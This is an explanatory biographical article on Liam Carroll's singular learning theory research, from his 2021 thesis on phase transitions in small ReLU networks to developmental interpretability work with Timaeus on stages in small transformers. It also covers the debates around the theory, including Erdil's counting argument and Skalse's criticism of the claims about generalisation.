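# Liam Carroll: from mathematics at the University of Melbourne to AI safety research with Timaeus

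## Mathematics at Melbourne and the 2021 thesis on phase transitions

Liam Carroll is an Australian mathematician who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing harm. He holds a research post at the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit concerned with responsible AI. Timaeus, a nonprofit that bases its safety research on a branch of mathematical statistics called singular learning theory (SLT), co-funds the post. Carroll wrote a master's thesis on SLT in 2021, when few AI researchers took notice of it, and most of his later research draws on it.

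Carroll completed a Master's in Mathematics at the University of Melbourne in 2021, according to the Gradient Institute's profile *Liam Carroll*. *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a page on his website, dates his thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, to October 2021 and names Daniel Murfet as supervisor. Neither page mentions an undergraduate degree, though Carroll lists a Diploma of Music in clarinet performance.

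Murfet was then a mathematician at Melbourne. According to MATS's profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he worked in algebraic geometry, mathematical logic, some mathematical physics and, most recently, statistical learning theory, and he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. Sumio Watanabe, the Japanese mathematician who developed SLT over some twenty years, built it on Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry that lets one rewrite a badly behaved function near a difficult point in a simple standard form. In Filan's May 2024 podcast interview, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said that he and his collaborators had been looking at the theory for three or four years, which puts Carroll's thesis near the start of their work on it.

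In the thesis, Carroll set out to use SLT to explain why neural networks generalise, that is, why they predict well on data outside their training set, when classical statistics suggests that models with so many parameters should overfit. He also aimed to work out what a "phase transition" in a neural network is, and to give examples.

### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting w of its parameters. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), which gives a weight to every setting, and multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the data under that setting. Normalising the result gives the posterior, which for n data points is proportional to φ(w)·e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on the data. When n is large, even a small difference in loss has a large effect on the posterior.

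Classical statistics describes the posterior well for "regular" models, such as linear regression. A model is regular if different parameter settings give different distributions and every small change to the parameters changes the distribution at a non-zero rate. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix has full rank. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the single best setting. Every setting of a regular model with d parameters has the same complexity penalty, (d/2) log n, where n is the number of data points.

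Neural networks break both conditions. Carroll worked with about the smallest ones in which the breakage is interesting: two inputs, one layer of d hidden nodes, and one output,

f(x) = c + the sum over nodes i of qᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each node has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, so the network has 4d + 1 parameters. Now double a node's incoming weights and its bias, and halve its outgoing weight. The function does not change at all. In a stripped-down version with one input, q · ReLU(wx), and data from the function θ₀ · ReLU(x) with θ₀ positive, the excess loss is proportional to (wq − θ₀)². It is zero along the whole curve wq = θ₀. The best settings form a valley floor with no lowest point, and a bell curve cannot approximate a valley.

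That scaling symmetry is enough to make every ReLU network singular, but it is present everywhere in parameter space and so does nothing to separate one solution from another. The same goes for swapping the order of the hidden nodes. Murfet, talking to Filan, called this sort of symmetry "kind of boring", and located the interest of SLT in degeneracies that differ from one region to the next. Carroll's networks have two of those:

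- **Node degeneracy.** A network with more nodes than it needs can switch one off, or let two nodes share a job that one could do.
- **Orientation reversal.** If the weights of a group of nodes sum to zero, one can reverse the direction of all of them, adjust the constant c, and get the same function back.

Carroll proved in the thesis that the scaling, swapping, degeneracy and reversal symmetries are the only ones these networks have. The proof makes the experiments possible because it identifies in advance where the posterior could concentrate. It assumes that inputs range over the whole plane, but the experiments drew inputs from a bounded square, where further symmetries can in principle appear.

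### The learning coefficient and the free energy

Parameters can move along a valley without changing the loss, so subtracting one parameter for each valley gives a reasonable first approximation of the effective parameter count, though it can fail where valleys cross. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a sceptical post about the theory, explains that with ten parameters, one valley leaves nine effective parameters and a point where two valleys cross leaves eight. But with two parameters and excess loss ½w₁²w₂², two valleys cross at the origin, and the same subtraction leaves no effective parameters, as if the parameters had no influence on the function.

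Watanabe's measure instead uses the volume of the set of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in the mathematical literature. If the excess loss is w², reducing ε a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, reduces how far w can be from the optimum tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, so λ = 1/2. If it is w⁴, the same change in ε reduces that distance only from about 0.32 to 0.1, so λ = 1/4. λ is lower when the loss is flatter around its minimum.

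In a regular model with d parameters, λ equals d/2, so 2λ serves as an effective parameter count. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often far below it. The count can be a fraction, as in the w⁴ case, which has half an effective parameter. Where the two valleys cross, λ is 1/2, which gives one effective parameter, a much more sensible count than zero.

The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of the posterior weight in it before normalisation, so a region with low free energy is one where the posterior concentrates. Watanabe proved that for large n

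F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the best point in the region and λ is the learning coefficient there. In a regular model the second term is the same everywhere and only accuracy can separate two regions. In a singular model regions differ in both terms, and because n grows much faster than log n, the balance between them shifts as data come in.

Suppose solution A has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, while solution B is more accurate but more complicated, with loss 0.08 and λ = 10. B has the lower free energy once its advantage in loss, 0.02n, exceeds its extra complexity penalty, 8 log n. With natural logarithms, and ignoring the smaller terms the formula leaves out, this happens at n of about 3,230.

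| Data points n | F for A | F for B | Where the posterior concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 149.1 | A |
| 3,230 | 339.2 | 339.2 | evenly divided |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 892.1 | B |

The changeover is abrupt because the ratio of posterior weights is the exponential of the difference in free energy. The odds are about 190 to 1 in favour of A three hundred data points before the crossing, and about the same in favour of B three hundred points after it.

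The formula also has consequences for generalisation. The expected loss on a new data point equals the expected rise in free energy from adding that point, which for a given region is roughly L + λ/n. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ will therefore predict better. This is how SLT explains why a network with a huge number of parameters need not overfit, since its effective number of parameters may be small at the solution where the posterior concentrates. However, the solution with the most posterior weight is not always the one that predicts best. In the example, B predicts better than A from n = 400 onwards, but the posterior puts more weight on A until n = 3,230, because free energy accumulates prediction losses from the first data point, including B's larger early ones. A low λ also doesn't guarantee a simple function in the everyday sense, because that depends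 on how the architecture maps parameters to functions.

Watanabe's result is about large n, and at small n the omitted terms can change which region has more posterior weight. Carroll later built a one-parameter teaching example with an accurate region (λ = 1/2) and a simpler region (λ = 1/4) whose loss is 0.1 higher. Exact numerical integration puts more posterior weight on the simpler region until n reaches about 17. The two-term formula puts more weight on the accurate region at every n, because 0.1n is always larger than 0.25 log n.

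### The experiments

The term "phase" in SLT comes from physics. Water at a given temperature is in the state with the lowest free energy, which changes from liquid to gas at 100°C. In SLT, a phase is a region of parameter space around a singularity of interest, and the sample size, the prior or the true distribution that generates the data may vary in place of temperature. A first-order transition occurs when one phase replaces another as the one with the lowest free energy. In Carroll's account, a second-order transition occurs when two phases merge, or when one appears or vanishes.

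In each experiment, a small "true" network generated the data and a network of the same form served as the model. Carroll varied the true distribution by changing a single number that deformed the true network. Inputs were drawn uniformly from the square between −1 and 1 on each axis, and each parameter had a standard normal prior. For each value of that number, Carroll sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle rolling over the loss surface so that it visits regions in proportion to their posterior weight. He averaged four trials of 20,000 samples each. On 24 June 2023 he published the most accessible account of these experiments as the fourth post of the LessWrong sequence that grew out of the thesis.

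The first experiment used two hidden nodes, which gave the model nine parameters. The weights of the two true nodes pointed in different directions, and the experiment varied an angle θ that rotated them towards each other. At θ = π/2 (90 degrees) they coincided, and the true function became 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), which a single node can compute. A two-node model can represent that function in two ways. Both nodes can stay active and each produce part of the output, or one can switch off while the other has a weight of double length, which leaves only five parameters in use.

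At 90 degrees the posterior was concentrated on the solution with one node switched off, and the shared solution had hardly any weight, as expected from the difference in complexity. More strikingly, the posterior had shifted to the one-node solution at θ ≈ 1.26, about 72 degrees, when the true function still needed two nodes. Between 72 and 90 degrees, most of the posterior weight was therefore on a network that was slightly wrong but much simpler. This is the A-and-B trade-off, except that the true function changes instead of n. As the angle grew, the error of the one-node network shrank until the network's simplicity outweighed it. Carroll classed the shift as a first-order transition.

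Two technical points weaken the link to the formula a little. Watanabe's main theorem requires a smooth (strictly, analytic) loss, which ReLU networks lack, so λ is not properly defined for them. Carroll instead used a later bound of Watanabe's, which replaces λ with half the parameter count of the smallest adequate network. This gives 4.5 for two nodes and 2.5 for one. The prior is also centred on zero, which itself makes a switched-off node more likely. Carroll saw the same behaviour with flatter priors, but the sampler became unstable and he did not pursue this further. The transition is probably not an artefact of the prior, though its exact angle might well depend on it.

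For the second experiment, Carroll used three hidden nodes whose true weights pointed 120 degrees apart and summed to zero. Reversing all three weights then gives the same function, because in the central region of the input plane the original nodes are all off, while the reversed nodes are all on and cancel out. Carroll then varied ϑ to stretch one true weight from length 1 to length 3, which breaks the cancellation.

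Even at ϑ = 1, where both arrangements fit perfectly, the posterior gave more weight to the one without cancellation. The cancelling arrangement never had the greater weight at any setting, so there was no first-order transition. At ϑ ≈ 2 it disappeared from the samples, which Carroll identified as a second-order transition in which a phase ceases to exist. He thought this unsurprising, since the cancelling arrangement no longer reproduces the true function for any ϑ above 1. It is less clear why it had less weight at ϑ = 1. A calculation on a simpler case in the thesis suggests that the cause is the errors that imperfect cancellation leaves in the central region. Carroll speculated that the two arrangements have the same λ and differ only in finer geometry, in which case the two-term formula cannot distinguish them.

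Both findings rest on where the samples fell. Carroll did not estimate free energies or learning coefficients for these networks, because sampling methods could not do so reliably. The samples are adequate evidence for the first experiment, where the weight plainly moves from one region to another. They are weaker evidence for the second, because samples would also be absent if a phase survived with very little weight.

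### From the posterior to trained networks

An asymptotic formula gives little indication of whether a jump will occur in any particular finite system, and Murfet told Filan that some scepticism had been reasonable even about toy models. Carroll's first experiment showed that a jump can occur in a real, though small, neural network, with the posterior jumping as accuracy and complexity trade off.

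Engineers, however, usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single parameter setting to reduce the loss, rather than by sampling a posterior. The posterior does not depend on training time. Murfet has explicitly distinguished the two cases, using "Bayesian phase transition" only for a sudden shift of the posterior as the number of samples grows. The thesis experiments are even further removed from training because they varied the true distribution, rather than training time or sample size. They therefore do not establish that the free energy formula explains a sudden change in a training run.

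One reason to expect some connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is that modern transformers, the networks behind language models, are often trained on each example only once, so training steps and sample size rise together. Carroll has agreed that this narrows the gap between the two. But Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification. He treated it as a source of guesses to test, and the later work on transformers uses it the same way.

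In SLT, the geometry near a singularity can matter even if a trained network does not sit exactly on it. The free energy adds up weight over a whole neighbourhood, and settings close to a degenerate one compute almost the same function. This is a good answer to another worry, that exact degeneracies never occur in practice because a parameter setting drawn at random has a switched-off node with probability zero.

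Network size is the harder limit, because Bayesian sampling takes a lot of computation even with nine or thirteen parameters, and nobody has a complete list of symmetries to check the samples against for larger networks. Carroll described the two-layer result as "a seed from which to generalise to deeper nets". Progress has been slow in places. In December 2025, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) was still testing the theory in toy settings, and in 2024 Murfet considered it unclear whether phases and phase transitions in the SLT sense are relevant to very large models.

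## From the thesis to AI safety: grants and explanatory writing, 2022 to 2023

After his thesis, Carroll worked as a lead guide on the Overland Track in 2022/23 rather than going straight into research. He says he completed the six-day walk through the Tasmanian wilderness more than 16 times in twelve months. According to his Gradient Institute profile, he also taught music and mathematics, and worked as a research assistant at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, an Australian research centre, where he built a simulation of a music recommender using ChatGPT. The profile gives no date for this work, but the simulation must be later than the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

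Neither source explains what drew him to AI safety. On his research page, Carroll mentions only a "newfound interest in AI Safety and Alignment". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Gradient Institute's profile says he wants powerful AI to be safe and beneficial, but it describes him after he joined the field.

The earliest posts indexed under Singular Learning Theory (SLT) on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, date from January 2023. Jesse Hoogland, who later co-founded Timaeus, published a popular introduction to SLT on 18 January. An interview with Murfet followed on 6 February, and a workshop on SLT and alignment was announced on 1 April. Carroll later recalled that when he was writing his own posts "basically nobody knew anything about SLT".

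In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, gave Carroll $8,000 for six weeks of writing about SLT. The grant was small for the fund, which reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000, over the sixteen months to the end of April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The fund had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because it had less money to give.

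### Distilling Singular Learning Theory

Carroll published the five posts of the resulting sequence between 16 and 24 June 2023, with Murfet as "editor-in-chief". In the introduction, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, he said readers would need some Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but no algebraic geometry. He thought AI researchers had probably neglected the theory because of its algebraic geometry and Bayesian setting. He wrote that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their implications for modern deep learning and possible use for alignment were "still speculative".

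Carroll had planned a final post on alignment but dropped it when a separate post in July introduced developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. As a result, the sequence is almost entirely about statistics and contains very little about AI safety.

In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll derived the classical complexity penalty, (d/2) log n, to show where the derivation fails. The total posterior weight before normalisation is the integral of e^(−nL(w)) times the prior over parameter space. Near the best setting of a regular model, the loss is a quadratic bowl, so the integrand is a bell curve whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to 1/√n. Multiplying the widths gives n^(−d/2), whose negative logarithm is (d/2) log n. The full answer also has the square root of the determinant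 of the Fisher information matrix in its denominator, and in a singular model that determinant can be zero, in which case the formula divides by zero.

We can find what replaces it by measuring the widths again. If the loss rises as w⁴ in some direction, the width shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so that direction contributes (1/4) log n instead of (1/2) log n. If the loss is locally a product of even powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, then λ is the reciprocal of the largest exponent, here 1/4. Most losses have to be rewritten in this form using Hironaka's theorem, and the calculation of λ then has to account for the change of coordinates.

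Carroll began the next post, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, with ordinary curve fitting. He took noisy data from a quadratic and scored polynomials of different degrees by loss plus a complexity penalty, where lower is better. The quadratic scored 62.80, a straight line 63.09 and a cubic 64.83. A degree-15 polynomial had the lowest loss but scored 87.22. To compare regular models this way, a statistician has to fit each one separately. In a singular model, simple and complicated solutions are in different regions of the same parameter space, so the comparison is already part of the posterior.

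He illustrated this with a one-parameter model with excess loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴. Both w = −1 and w = 1 are perfect solutions, but the loss is flatter around w = 1, where λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2, and the posterior puts more weight there. In a second version, w = 1 is slightly less accurate, so with enough data the posterior moves to w = −1. A reader suggested that gradient descent would not make this move, because it could not get out of the valley at w = 1. Carroll agreed, and noted that gradient descent also gets stuck in the nearest valley in the first version. He suspected that something about high-dimensional spaces changes this, but called it "very much an open problem".

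Carroll included the same caveat in the post, adding "...sort of" directly after announcing that SLT explains why neural networks can generalise well. He thought gradient descent and Bayesian sampling were roughly equivalent and cited experiments by Mingard and colleagues in support. Another reader was unimpressed and asked whether the theory made concrete predictions about network design. Carroll answered that it did not yet, but that it could predict why certain phase transitions happen.

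He also warned that a formula for large n must be used carefully when n is finite. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical post, makes this point much more forcefully. It argues that for networks with many parameters, the approximation error could be very large at realistic amounts of data, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The sequence does not answer this objection, because all its worked examples are tiny.

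The last two posts present the thesis results, first the list of symmetries and then the experiments. Carroll sketched why the list is complete. A two-layer ReLU network computes a surface made of flat pieces, and each working node puts one straight crease in it. Two networks that compute the same function must have the same creases, so he could match their nodes crease by crease and then compare the slopes on either side. He also concluded that adding nodes can improve accuracy without forcing the posterior onto a more complicated solution, because a wide network contains every narrower one as a special case, with the extra nodes switched off.

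The fourth post also gives a small example of a second-order transition. When the two valleys of the one-parameter model merge, the loss becomes w⁶ and λ falls to 1/6, lower than at either original solution.

Carroll framed the sequence as a contrast between SLT and a classical theory that counts parameters, which one commenter called a bit of a straw man. VC theory, a central part of classical learning theory, counts the distinct behaviours that a class of models can produce, not its parameters. The commenter granted that VC theory also fails to explain why neural networks generalise. The complaint seems fair to me as a point about history, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of the sequence.

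### The June 2023 meeting

Carroll wrote the sequence to accompany a two-week meeting in Berkeley, California, from 19 June to 1 July 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) describes a first week of tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, and a second week of research talks. Lin also made an argument missing from the sequence, that understanding what knowledge an AI system contains and how training puts it there seems useful for alignment, though Lin did not expect this to solve alignment on its own. In a talk at the meeting, Carroll used simple loss landscapes to show why λ matters for phase transitions, and then presented the thesis experiments.

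### Does counting do the same job?

Ege Erdil raised the most basic objection to the sequence in a comment on its introduction and turned it into a post, *My impression of singular learning theory*, on 18 June 2023. Erdil suspected that a simple counting argument gives the same insights without appealing to singularities.

Suppose each of a network's N parameters is a single bit, so there are 2^N settings. Erdil defined the complexity of a function as N log 2 minus the logarithm of the number of settings that compute it. For example, if a network has ten parameters, and 512 of its 1,024 settings compute function f while only one computes function g, then f has a complexity of one bit and g of ten bits. A learner that picks at random among settings with equal loss will find f 512 times as often as g. Erdil argued that gradient descent behaves roughly like such a learner, except that it also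 favours settings with lower loss. It would therefore favour simple functions, provided that the functions computed by many settings are the simple ones.

One commenter liked the presentation but saw little practical advantage in it. SLT already defines λ by measuring a volume of nearly optimal settings, which takes only calculus, and uses algebraic geometry to compute it. A count of settings depends on details such as how a computer stores its numbers, and it is unclear how anyone would calculate it. Another commenter noted that the idea of a bias towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s. In this commenter's view, SLT adds the claim that the posterior gathers around the most singular points as data accumulate, but there is no apparent reason why gradient descent should go there.

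A third reply tested the two accounts on an example in which the network computes θ₁θ₂x and the correct function is zero. Every setting with θ₁ = 0 or θ₂ = 0 computes the correct function, so Erdil's measure cannot distinguish between them. According to SLT, the posterior concentrates near the origin, where the two lines of solutions cross. Erdil answered that counting settings on a fine grid would also show this concentration if the count included settings that are almost correct, and asked why it matters which setting a learner finds when the function is the same.

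It can matter because training stops before it reaches an exact solution. If both parameters are 0.1 too high, a network near the origin computes 0.01x, while one near θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1 computes 0.11x, an error eleven times as large.

Erdil was right that one doesn't need algebraic geometry to see why a learner might prefer simple functions. But Erdil's count leaves out the amount of data. It treats a function's complexity as a fixed number, whereas the penalty in SLT, λ log n, grows as more data arrive. Both accounts allow a switch from a simple function to a more accurate one, but at different sample sizes. That difference matters to someone interested in phase transitions, as Carroll was, but may not matter to someone who only wants to know why networks generalise.

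The counting argument also depends on treating gradient descent as a random sampler, which is the sequence's weak point too. A commenter cited a paper suggesting that the noise in gradient descent does not have the form this assumption requires. Someone in the same thread used the argument to predict the best learning rate for a large language model, and the prediction was badly wrong.

### The dispute over "generalisation"

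Joar Skalse, who attended the Berkeley meeting, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. Much of it concerns SLT in general, but Skalse also argued that the title of Carroll's second post, "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", wrongly suggests that the theory explains why neural networks generalise.

Skalse's counterexample is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials of degree up to four. The coefficients of the higher powers are products of several parameters, which creates many redundant directions. Skalse claimed that if one fits this model to a single data point, x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions that fit equally well. Murfet wasn't sure that this example works, but agreed that one could build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ.

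Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering it, apart from some gaps such as the difference between gradient descent and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. SLT does not answer that, and Skalse agreed that this was the substance of the criticism.

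Carroll defended the title as ambiguous enough. He could have written that networks "can obey" Occam's razor, but thought this would obscure the main point. Because almost nobody knew the theory, he preferred to catch readers' attention first and explain the details later. He also considered the polynomial model pathological, and in his own experiments the posterior had favoured the one-node network, which is also simpler in the everyday sense. Skalse agreed that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but said that this is an extra assumption that does not follow from the theorems.

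I think Skalse had the stronger argument about the title. The body of the post is careful and refers to a "capacity" to generalise, but Murfet had met people at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere who believed that SLT had settled the second question, and he called the criticism of the messaging fair. Skalse was more favourable about the sequence's main subject, considering SLT a good framework for studying phase transitions. Skalse also did not share the common worry about gradient descent, which Skalse considered quite similar to Bayesian sampling, and thanked Carroll for the posts, which had been "very helpful" for learning the basics.

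### Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition

By then Carroll had moved on to a case where one could compare the posterior with actual training runs. On 8 November 2023 he and Edmund Lau published *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a post explaining a paper Lau had written with Murfet and others. Lightspeed Grants supported Carroll's work on the post. The Gradient Institute's profile says Lightspeed funded him as an independent researcher on developmental interpretability, but neither the profile nor his own site gives the amount.

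The paper is *Dynamical and Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* by Chen and colleagues (2023). The toy model, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a small network that compresses a list of inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs the list. With six inputs and two hidden dimensions, the weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one for each input. When only one input is active at a time, two arrows interfere if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Four arrows in a square therefore reconstruct four inputs perfectly, but the network loses the other two. Six arrows in a hexagon keep every input, but neighbouring arrows interfere somewhat, and negative biases partly suppress this interference.

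Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and found that regular polygons such as these are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Their analysis indicated that the posterior moves between polygons as the sample size grows, and that the polygons' learning coefficients determine when. When they trained the network by gradient descent, the loss stayed on a plateau near one of the same critical points, then dropped quickly as the network moved to another. The estimated learning coefficient tended to rise at these drops. The posterior and the trained network thus both moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complicated, accurate ones.

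Carroll and Lau presented these plateaus as stages of development, and used SLT to explain the order of the stages and the forms the network takes in them. This is better evidence for a link between SLT and training than the thesis experiments, which involved no gradient descent. However, it comes from a network with 18 parameters, and Chen and colleagues only conjectured that jumps in training have Bayesian counterparts.

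## Research with the Timaeus group from 2023

Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) launched Timaeus on 22 October 2023 with the post *Announcing Timaeus*. They had been planning it since June, the month of the Berkeley meeting, and had raised $142,000 through the funding platform Manifund. Hoogland became executive director, van Wingerden took on operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel strategy and outreach.

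Carroll was an early collaborator with Timaeus. Both published versions of the group's announcement list him under "Friends and Collaborators" as an independent AI safety researcher, and neither supports calling him a co-founder. On LessWrong, Timaeus credited Murfet with establishing the research agenda but left him out of the core team, while the version on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community, includes him as research director. Carroll was still independent in February 2024, when Timaeus published its first progress report. In January 2025 he gave both Timaeus and the Gradient Institute as his affiliations on a paper.

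In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found an alignment organisation, Sequent. Two weeks later Geoffrey Irving, another founder, announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be called Resolution. Carroll is not on its seven-person founding team.

### The bet on phase transitions

The founders of Timaeus thought their research programme was worthwhile if many of the important structures in a neural network form in phase transitions. They did not know whether this was true, and made finding out one of their top priorities. If it was, researchers who could detect and understand those transitions might be able to build tests that catch dangerous capabilities or values as they develop. The founders also set out the strongest criticism they knew of, that nobody could yet tell how common phase transitions are in training or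 whether they are a good target for alignment work.

A reader pressed this point under the announcement. Many realistic networks have S-shaped loss curves, in which the loss stays fairly flat, drops quickly and flattens out again. The reader doubted that these curves had anything to do with phase transitions in the physicist's sense, which are roughly changes in the minimum of some energy.

In his reply, Murfet distinguished Bayesian phase transitions, which happen to the posterior, from what he called dynamical ones, in which a training run stays near one critical point of the loss for a while and then moves to another. SLT connects the two because critical points of the loss also dominate the phases of the posterior. If a training run moves from a less accurate solution to a more accurate one, the free energy formula implies that the posterior would make the same move at some sample size,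 provided that the more accurate solution has the higher learning coefficient. If its coefficient were lower, it would have the lower free energy from the start and there would be no switch.

This makes a vague question measurable, since one can estimate the two coefficients and compare them. Murfet acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in realistic networks, but was "reasonably confident" that they exist. He also said the programme could fail if a few large transitions, such as the onset of in-context learning, are easy to see but the changes that matter for alignment are too small to find without a great deal of computation or much better methods.

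Four months later, Timaeus had started calling the transitions it found in small transformers "developmental stages", because they were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The new term is more accurate but weaker, since a slow change with a recognisable start and end need not reflect an underlying phase transition.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

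In his thesis, Carroll had no reliable way to estimate learning coefficients. In 2023 Edmund Lau, George Wang, Murfet and Susan Wei, a statistician at Melbourne, proposed a method that works on much larger networks. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ at one point w* of parameter space. To estimate it, one perturbs the trained network slightly, many times over, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

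λ̂(w*) = nβ · (average of L(w) over the perturbed settings − L(w*)).

The perturbed settings are samples from a version of the posterior that stays close to w*, with density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here β controls how far the samples may climb up the loss surface, and γ controls how strongly they are pulled back towards w*.

A network with one parameter shows why this gives the right number. If the excess loss is w² and we ignore the pull, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Watanabe's volume definition of λ gives the same values. With nβ = 30, the average rise is 0.017 in the first case and 0.008 in the second. The samples spread further from the optimum in the second case, but the loss rises less because the valley is so flat.

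For a transformer, researchers draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters slightly in a direction that reduces the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. For each estimate in the 2025 paper that Carroll led, he and his colleagues ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. The estimate depends on the step size and on nβ, so they tried a range of values and looked for a region where changing the step size no longer changed the estimate.

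Timaeus reported accurate estimates for networks with up to 100 million parameters, but these were deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinearities of networks used in practice. A more basic problem with following the LLC through training is that the theory defines it at a local minimum of the loss, and a network halfway through training is generally not at one. In *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a 2024 post about their first transformer study, the researchers admitted to a "slight sleight of hand" on this point. Their working hypothesis was that the network is at a critical point for some part of the data, but they had no theory to support it. The estimator still returns a stable number with suitable settings, so the case for using it during training depends on whether that number tracks anything else.

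### Stages in two small transformers

The first transformer paper Carroll worked on addressed that question. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) released it in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Hoogland led the work on one of the two transformers, and Wang, a research assistant at Timaeus, led the work on the other. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the final text, Wei advised on LLC estimation, and Murfet had the original idea and coordinated the project. Carroll, funded by Lightspeed Grants, helped with the coding, experiments and analysis for Hoogland's transformer.

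Both transformers acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the parameters. Wang's was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Hoogland's had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each of its inputs was a series of pairs (x, y), in which y was a linear function of x plus noise. The function stayed the same within a series but changed from one series to the next, so the network had to infer it from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

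The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. This gave five stages for each network, LM1 to LM5 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression model. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow which |
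| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learned common phrases and began to use word order |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Formed the first half of a circuit for in-context learning |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Completed the circuit and began to learn in context |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | Final convergence |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learned to predict zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to do regression in context |
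| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Got worse on unusually large inputs; many internal weights went to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The loss of weights spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs. To test whether the model used word order in LM2, they set the part of the network that encodes position to zero and measured the loss again. This made the model's predictions noticeably worse from LM2 onwards. They also took the 1,000 most common phrases of a given length and compared the loss on the last token of each with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model's advantage on phrases of three and four tokens rose sharply in LM2.

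The circuit in LM3 and LM4 is an induction circuit, which researchers at Anthropic had described in 2022. If "Liam Carroll" appears early in a passage, the circuit predicts "Carroll" when "Liam" appears again. An attention head (a component that moves information between positions) in the first layer records, at "Carroll", that the previous token was "Liam". A head in the second layer later uses this record to find "Carroll" and predict it. Hoogland and colleagues scored each head on how strongly it attended to the relevant position. The scores of two first-layer heads rose over LM3 and LM4, and those of two second-layer heads rose in LM4. In LM4, the model's loss late in a passage also fell relative to its loss near the beginning, the usual sign of in-context learning. The heads had begun to read from and write to the same internal channels in LM2, before any measurable change in the model's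 outputs or attention patterns.

The checks are informative because none of them uses the LLC. The stage boundaries came from a curve that requires no knowledge of tokens, phrases or circuits, yet they roughly matched changes that someone who knew about them would look for. Several stages also don't show up in the loss curve. But the match is loose in places, since the first-layer heads developed across two stages and LR5 contains no known development. The researchers chose which properties to measure, and they studied only two small networks. They described these as case studies and left for later work the question of whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, or the reverse.

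The stages in which the LLC fell, LM3, LR3 and LR4, are harder to explain. In Carroll and Lau's account of the toy model, learning proceeds from simple solutions to complicated ones, so λ should rise. But a fall in λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy. In LR3 and LR4 the network did seem to become simpler, since its output came to depend on fewer of its parameters. There was no such explanation for LM3. Hoogland and colleagues called a full theory of these stages an open problem.

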